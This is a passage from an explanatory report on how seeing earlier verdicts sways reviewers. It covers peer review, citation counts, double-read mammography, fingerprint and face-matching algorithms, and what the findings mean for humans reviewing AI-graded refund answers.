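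The first page of every paper had a short checklist for authors. For 68 reviewers, the checklist showed only that the authors had submitted their code. For the other 65, it also showed that NeurIPS had rejected the paper in 2019. The researchers assigned the checklists at random and compared reviewers of the same paper, so differences in quality between papers can't explain the result.

Reviewers who knew that a paper had been rejected gave it an overall score 0.78 points lower on a 10-point scale than other reviewers did, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 1.30. On 5-point scales, they scored its quality 0.46 points lower, its clarity 0.44 lower and its significance 0.36 lower. They also scored its originality 0.21 lower, but that difference could be due to chance. Both groups were equally confident in their scores.

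A drop of 0.78 is modest, but it could decide whether a borderline paper is accepted. Stelmakh and colleagues cite figures from ICML 2012, where papers averaging 2.67 out of 4 were six times as likely to be accepted as papers averaging 2.33. With three reviewers, that gap amounts to one point from one reviewer. The higher-scoring papers were probably also better, so that point doesn't explain the whole difference in acceptance.

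The result could have gone the other way, since a paper may have improved after review and people sometimes think better of work labelled as revised. However, the checklist included a rejection but no information about changes. The drop resembles GPT-4.1's flat deduction from the creative-writing answer with a history of failure.

The lower scores may have been justified. A real rejection is some evidence that a paper is weak, although reviewers at these conferences often disagree, so good papers also get rejected. Stelmakh and colleagues had no independent measure of what each paper deserved and take no position on whether the effect is desirable. They also warn against applying the result to senior reviewers, since novices may have assumed that more experienced people had good reasons for rejecting the paper.

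The organisers chose whom to invite to ICML by judging the quality of the written reviews with the scores removed. They invited 32 of the 68 reviewers who had not heard of a rejection (47 per cent) and 20 of the 65 who had (31 per cent). The news may have led some reviewers to look less carefully for a paper's strengths, but the difference could also be due to chance (p = 0.075).

### Citation counts and a meaningless code

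A citation count is a looser kind of earlier verdict, since it shows how many other researchers found a paper worth mentioning. Bornmann and Ganser (2025), in *Are quality assessments in science affected by anchoring effects?*, asked 12,041 researchers to rate a paper they had cited years before, on a scale from 1 to 100. Some saw the paper's real citation count, and others saw a random number from 1 to 99 that served as their survey access code. Both groups first said whether the paper's quality was higher or lower than the number, then rated it. A control group saw no number.

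The analysis compared ratings of the same paper. An access code ten points higher raised the rating by about 1 point, or by 0.7 among people who knew the code was meant to influence them. Citation counts had no significant effect on ratings of overall quality. Ten more citations went with a rating 0.3 points higher among people who did not know the number's purpose and 0.1 points higher among those who did, though the margin of error allows for increases of up to about 0.8 and 0.6 points.

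It seems odd that a meaningless access code should matter more than a citation count, which is a real sign of other researchers' interest. Researchers may have firm views about how little citations prove, while few people think to guard against an access code. Bornmann and Ganser suggest instead that citation counts reflect quality, so the displayed count adds nothing once the analysis accounts for a paper's quality. Their own estimates make this doubtful, since they imply that ten extra citations went with only about 0.15 points of extra quality in the respondents' own opinion. Opinions and counts were often far apart, and anyone who gave the displayed count real weight would have moved towards it.

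An earlier survey by the same team had the opposite result, with an effect for citation counts and none for access codes. But in that survey, the groups had rated different papers, and people typed in the code without comparing it with anything. The random number may have influenced people in the later study because they had to make a comparison. If so, asking reviewers whether a new answer beats the old score of 40 could strengthen the old score's influence.

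All of these effects are small, and the sample is unusual. Fewer than 3 per cent of the people invited took part, and the papers were among the most cited in their fields. Knowing the paper well made no clear difference to the effect.

### Numbers with and without reasons

The grant experiments provide little evidence that the source of a score explains why some earlier judgements move reviewers more than others. The researchers varied whether the invented scores supposedly came from people in the evaluator's own field or another one, and it made no significant difference. A student may still be swayed more by a leading conference's rejection than a professor is by an anonymous score.

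Relevance doesn't explain the results well either. The relevant citation counts had little effect, slightly less than the irrelevant access codes. Both effects were weak compared with that of the grant scores, which were on the evaluator's own scale and described the same proposal. A prior score on a review screen resembles the grant scores in both respects.

New evidence may matter more. The reviewers in Liu and colleagues' trial received a corrected graph that bore directly on one part of their verdict, and on that part they moved all the way to the control group's level. The grant evaluators and student reviewers received a verdict without reasons. They could look for faults that might explain it, but they had no specific claim to check, so they had to decide how far to trust people they knew nothing about. This comparison is only suggestive, because the experiments also differed in participants,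 tasks and scales, and Liu and colleagues' trial was small.

Conferences differ in how much of a paper's history they pass on. In 2020, IJCAI, a conference on artificial intelligence, required authors to put the full earlier reviews at the front of the paper, while NeurIPS asked authors to declare what they had changed since a rejection. In 2017, AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, showed some earlier reviews only to senior committee members, after the first round of reviewing. Stelmakh and colleagues tested only the effect of telling reviewers that a paper had been rejected, and leave fuller histories to future research. They suggest that organisers who worry about this effect could hide a paper's history until reviewers have formed their own opinion.

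A firm thinking of hiding old scores but keeping the notes could test this on its revised refund answers. One group of reviewers would see only the score of 40, another would see only the note that the refund period was wrong, and a third would see neither. The note would be worth keeping if it led reviewers to catch more answers that still had the wrong period, without rejecting more of the corrected ones.

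## Second readers in cancer screening and forensic matching

In breast screening, the right answer usually becomes known, whereas nobody knew what mark the exam scripts or what rating the employees really deserved. If a radiologist recalls a woman for further tests, the tests show whether she has cancer. If the radiologist wrongly clears her, the cancer is often discovered before her next screening. European guidelines recommend that two people read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), but programmes differ in whether the second reader can see the first one's verdict.

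### A blind second reader in the Netherlands

*Blinded double reading yields a higher programme sensitivity than non-blinded double reading* (Klompenhouwer, Voogd and colleagues, 2015) compared the two arrangements on 87,487 mammograms from the south of the Netherlands. The second radiologist saw the first one's decision only in alternate months. The programme recalled every woman whom either radiologist wanted to recall. The researchers then spent two years collecting the recalled women's test results and looking for cancers that both radiologists had missed.

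| | First verdict hidden | First verdict shown |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 44,491 | 42,996 |
| Women recalled, per 1,000 | 33 | 28 |
| Cancers found, per 1,000 | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| False alarms, per 1,000 | 26 | 22 |
| Cancers missed, per 1,000 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found) | 83% | 76% |

Hiding the first reader's verdict reduced missed cancers but increased false alarms. Clearing a mammogram is like approving an AI output, so these results correspond to fewer false approvals and more wrongful rejections.

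When the programme hid the first verdict, it found about 0.9 more cancers per 1,000 women and missed 0.6 fewer. The two figures differ because slightly more cancers came to light in the months when the verdict was hidden. The programme also recalled 4.4 more women per 1,000, of whom about 3.5 did not have cancer. That is roughly five extra recalls for each extra cancer found. The rate was only slightly better across all recalls, where 22 or 23 per cent of the women had cancer, so the blind readers were not choosing the extra women at random.

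The difference in cancers found could be due to chance (p = 0.14), but the difference in sensitivity probably isn't (p = 0.01). The number of cancers found also depends on how many women happened to have cancer in those months, which sensitivity takes into account.

A later Dutch study, *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018), measured the total contribution of a blind second reader. Compared with a single reader, adding the second raised detection from 6.2 to 7.0 cancers per 1,000 women and recalls from 30 to 36. In the earlier study, the gain from hiding the first verdict was about as large as this total contribution. This rough comparison suggests that a second reader who can see the first verdict may add very little.

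### What happens when the readers disagree

Under the Dutch rule, a second reader who copied a recall did not change the outcome, because the woman would have come back anyway, but copying an all-clear could leave a cancer undetected. If a third reader settles disagreements, copying a recall also matters, because the third reader never gets the chance to clear the woman.

In English breast screening centres, hiding the first reader's verdict from the second was associated with fewer recalls. These centres settle disagreements with a third reader or a group discussion, and their software can hide the first verdict by displaying only the word "Entered". Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, analysed the records of 1,119,191 women from 43 centres. When the first reader had recalled a woman at her first screening, the second reader agreed an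 estimated 74.7 per cent of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8 per cent if they couldn't. When the first reader had cleared her, the second recalled her about 2.3 per cent of the time either way.

After any third opinions, the centres recalled 39.6 women per 1,000 with the first verdict hidden and 41.6 with it visible. False alarms were 30.8 and 33.0 per 1,000, respectively. Sensitivity was almost identical, at 82.4 and 82.6 per cent. In England, hiding the first verdict was associated with fewer false alarms (wrongful rejections) and no clear change in missed cancers (false approvals).

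This evidence is weaker than the Dutch evidence because nobody assigned the English centres to either arrangement. First readers had no earlier verdict to copy, yet they also recalled 2.6 fewer women per 1,000 at centres where the second reader worked blind. That gap is larger than the final difference in recalls, so the centres' own habits could explain all of the final difference. However, Cooper and colleagues found a similar reduction at six centres that used both arrangements. Differences between centres also don't easily explain why second readers copied recalls. First readers who recall fewer women presumably pick the more suspicious cases, and second readers should agree with those recalls more often.

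The English readers copied recalls but not all-clears, which is puzzling because the Dutch result depends on copied all-clears. The rule for handling disagreements may have affected the readers' own decisions. A Dutch second reader who overruled an all-clear sent a woman for tests on their own authority, while an English one only asked for another opinion.

The Dutch team later had a third radiologist look back at the disagreements and decide whether to recall each woman. Cooper and colleagues report that recalls would have fallen to 22 per 1,000 with the first reader's verdict hidden, at a sensitivity of 76 per cent, and to 23 per 1,000 with it shown, at a sensitivity of 73 per cent. So hiding the verdict and adding a third reader would have found about the same share of cancers as showing the verdict and recalling everyone in dispute, with 22 recalls per 1,000 instead of 28. Hiding the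 verdict would have given the third radiologist more work, because disagreements accounted for 57 per cent of recalls with it hidden and 29 per cent with it shown. The third radiologist's decisions had no consequences for patients, so a radiologist might decide differently in a real clinic.

A firm that has two people review each refund answer therefore needs to choose its rule for disagreements before it can predict the effect of hiding the first verdict. If one rejection is enough to stop an answer, hiding the verdict can add rejections only by making the second reviewer less likely to copy an approval. If a third reviewer settles disagreements, hiding it can also let through good answers that the second reviewer would have rejected only because the first one had.

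### Fingerprint lists with the true match moved

When police find a fingerprint at a crime scene, a computer can search millions of stored prints and return a ranked list of similar ones, each with a score. An examiner then decides whether any of them matches. In *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, Dror and Wertheim (2011) tested whether the ranks and scores affect these decisions. Dror and colleagues published the work as a journal article in 2012. The researchers added test cases to the normal work of 23 qualified examiners, who did not know they were in a study.

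In the first experiment, each examiner received 160 crime-scene prints, each with a list of 10 or 20 candidates. About half of the lists contained the true match, in a position chosen by the researchers. Examiners failed to identify it 26.2 per cent of the time when it was at the top, 28.3 per cent when it was near the top, 31.3 per cent when it was near the bottom and 26.3 per cent when it was at the bottom. These differences could be due to chance.

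The examiners spent more time on the true match when it was at the top of the list. Among quick comparisons, they were also more likely to miss it when it was lower down. The researchers looked for this second pattern only after finding that position had no overall effect on missed matches, so it deserves some caution.

Examiners made only 49 false matches in more than 53,000 comparisons between prints from different people. In 37 of them, the examiner had declared more than one match on the same list, which suggests a slip such as a double click. The other 12 still clustered at the top of the lists, but the computer puts the most similar prints there, so they may have been the easiest to mistake for a match. Dror and Wertheim reply that examiners made false matches even when the true match was lower on the same list. This doesn't rule out similarity as the cause, because a very similar print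 can fool an examiner whether or not a better one comes later.

The test database held the prints of just over 3,000 people, so it probably contained few close lookalikes. A search of tens of millions of prints will find more lookalikes. One such search produced a remarkably similar print that led to a false identification in the Madrid bombing case.

Two more experiments altered the scores. Spreading them further apart had no clear overall effect on missed matches in either experiment. Shuffling the candidates increased missed matches in only one. In that experiment, the scores stayed in place while the prints moved, so true matches often ended up beside low scores, and their average score fell from 2,936 to 1,539. Examiners missed high-scoring matches less often, so the extra misses may have come from misleading scores rather than the loss of a useful order.

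None of the experiments had a group that worked without ranks and scores, so they show the effect of misleading ranks and scores but not the effect of hiding them. They suggest that a laboratory that shuffles the candidates should make sure no candidate appears beside the wrong score.

### Labels and confidence scores for faces

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 volunteers whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. The main analysis covers 343 of them and 12 difficult pairs. One group saw only the photographs. The others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", supposedly from a computer or another person. The label on each pair was correct for half of these volunteers and wrong for the other half.

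| Label | False matches | Missed matches | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 30% | 75% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 28% | 73% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 34% | 75% |

The "same person" label led to more false matches and fewer missed matches than the "different people" label. Overall accuracy did not change significantly.

Howard and colleagues used signal detection theory to separate two reasons why people's answers might change. People may become worse at telling matching faces from non-matching ones, or they may change how much similarity they require before calling a pair a match. The researchers found clear evidence only of the second, so a label seems mainly to have raised or lowered the similarity people required. It made no difference whether the label supposedly came from a computer or a person, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify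 someone (18 per cent) than a computer's (8 per cent).

These figures also give a rough estimate of how accurate a label must be to help. With equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs, people were right 77.5 per cent of the time with a correct label, 70.5 per cent with a wrong one and 75.5 per cent with none. If p is the share of labels that are correct, showing them improves accuracy when:

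77.5p + 70.5(1 − p) > 75.5

This is true when p is above about 0.71, close to the 0.74 for the AI fact-checker. The estimate is imprecise because the differences are small, and volunteers might have relied more on a source they knew was accurate.

People rely more on the algorithm when faces are harder to judge. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that the algorithm's decisions influenced people more when the faces were masked. Under the weighting model, this extra reliance need not be a mistake, provided that masks don't reduce the algorithm's accuracy as much as they reduce people's.

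Police software often shows a numerical confidence score instead of a label. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, showed 149 online participants a surveillance photograph of a robber and three candidates with randomly assigned scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated each candidate's similarity to the robber on a 7-point scale, giving average ratings of 4.21, 3.58 and 3.20, respectively.

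But the scores did not affect whom people accused. Of the 110 participants who picked one of the three candidates, 34.5 per cent chose the one scored 98, 31.8 per cent the one scored 90 and 33.6 per cent the one scored 84. All 110 were wrong, because the robber was not among the candidates. The high scores may have encouraged people to pick someone, but no group judged these faces without scores, so the experiment can't show whether hiding them would have prevented false accusations.

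Personal details affected the choice more than scores did. In a second task with different faces, the software supposedly revealed that one candidate had committed similar crimes, one had been in prison at the time of the robbery and one had served in the military. These details were also assigned at random. Of the 84 people who accused someone, 51 per cent chose the candidate with the criminal record. A quarter chose the man who had been in prison, so many participants may not have read the details carefully. Stewart and Kukucka suggest that a story may sway people more than a number does, but they note that the candidates were White in the task with scores and Black in the other, so the difference may have come from the faces.

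### Evidence first, scores later

Forensic scientists have developed several procedures that control when an examiner sees potentially biasing information. In linear sequential unmasking, the examiner studies the crime-scene print and records its features before seeing a suspect's print. Otherwise, a clear ridge in the suspect's print might lead the examiner to see the same ridge in a smudged part of the crime-scene print. Dror and Kukucka published an expanded version in 2021 that applies the idea to other kinds of decision. Under this version, examiners should never see irrelevant information, such as a suspect's criminal record. They should see relevant but potentially biasing information as late as possible and record how it changed their judgement.

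For the refund reviewer, this would mean reading the customer's question, looking up the returns policy and writing down the correct refund period before opening the AI's answer. This goes further than hiding the grader's score, because a fluent answer can itself influence how someone reads an ambiguous policy. It also takes longer, and it works only for tasks where the reviewer can say in advance what a correct output must contain, which excludes tasks like writing a poem.

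Stewart and Kukucka recommend hiding the scores and shuffling the candidates in lists of faces, as some fingerprint examiners have proposed for their own lists. A less strict option is to show the scores only after the examiner has made a first judgment, and to record any change to it. Stewart and Kukucka also recommend that a second examiner check the result without knowing the first one's verdict, as in the blind months of the Dutch screening programme.

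Shuffling the candidates does more harm when the ranking is good. If the true match is nearly always ranked first, it makes sense for an examiner to look hardest at the first candidate. With a shuffled list of 20, the examiner must give every candidate the same attention or risk hurrying past the right one.

Another proposal is to add faces of people who could not have committed the crime, such as lookalikes who had died before it happened. Picking one is certainly a mistake, so a police force could use these picks to estimate its rate of false matches. A firm could similarly add refund answers with known errors to the queue and count how many its reviewers approve with and without the grader's score.

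### When hiding a good verdict lowers accuracy

The obvious objection to these procedures is that a good algorithm's verdict is evidence, and people who never see it will make mistakes it could have prevented. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) provides figures that support this. The researchers showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and asked whether each pair showed the same person. After answering, participants saw the verdict of a simulated system and could revise their answer. The researchers had told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3 per cent of the time.

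Accuracy rose from 65.3 per cent before people saw the verdict to 78.9 per cent after. They switched to a correct verdict 1,513 times and to a wrong one 138 times. Hiding the verdict would have prevented those 138 errors but also the 1,513 corrections.

Still, people did much worse than the system alone. The published counts imply that when the system was right and they were wrong, they changed their answer only about half the time. They gave up roughly 70 per cent of their wrong guesses but only about a quarter of the wrong answers they had called definite. This is better evidence that people defend a first answer than the fact-checking experiments offered. It isn't conclusive, because no group saw the system's verdict before answering, and participants couldn't look at the photographs again once they had seen it.

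According to *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, a person and an algorithm can do better together than either does alone if the person corrects the algorithm's errors and defers to it where they would have been wrong themselves. The participants in the experiment by Hua and colleagues did neither reliably. On the few pairs that the system got wrong, seeing its answer reduced the number of correct answers they gave by 31 to 45 per cent, depending on how long they had seen the faces.

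Hua and colleagues also cite research in which statistically combining independent human and algorithmic decisions gave better results than either alone. Withholding the algorithm's verdict from the reviewer lowers accuracy if the algorithm is much better than the reviewer and makes different mistakes, and if nobody uses its verdict afterwards. This may be the case when an officer has a few seconds to check a passport, but a laboratory with weeks to examine a print can collect both opinions separately and then combine them.

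Stewart and Kukucka object to showing the information even when it would make examiners more accurate. If an algorithm picks out a suspect and an expert agrees, a court may treat these as two separate pieces of evidence, even though the expert was partly repeating the algorithm. This objection matters less to a firm that only wants to decide correctly about a refund answer, unless the firm also counts the grader's score separately.

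Showing reviewers the algorithm's verdict is also harder to justify when they review only what it has accepted. Suppose the refund firm's grader sends reviewers only the answers it approves. Every answer they see then has the same verdict, so the label can't help them find the bad ones, though it may make them less willing to reject anything. A numerical score could still help if answers that scored 66 were wrong more often than answers that scored 95. Even then, the firm could hide the scores from reviewers and use them only to choose which answers need a second reviewer.
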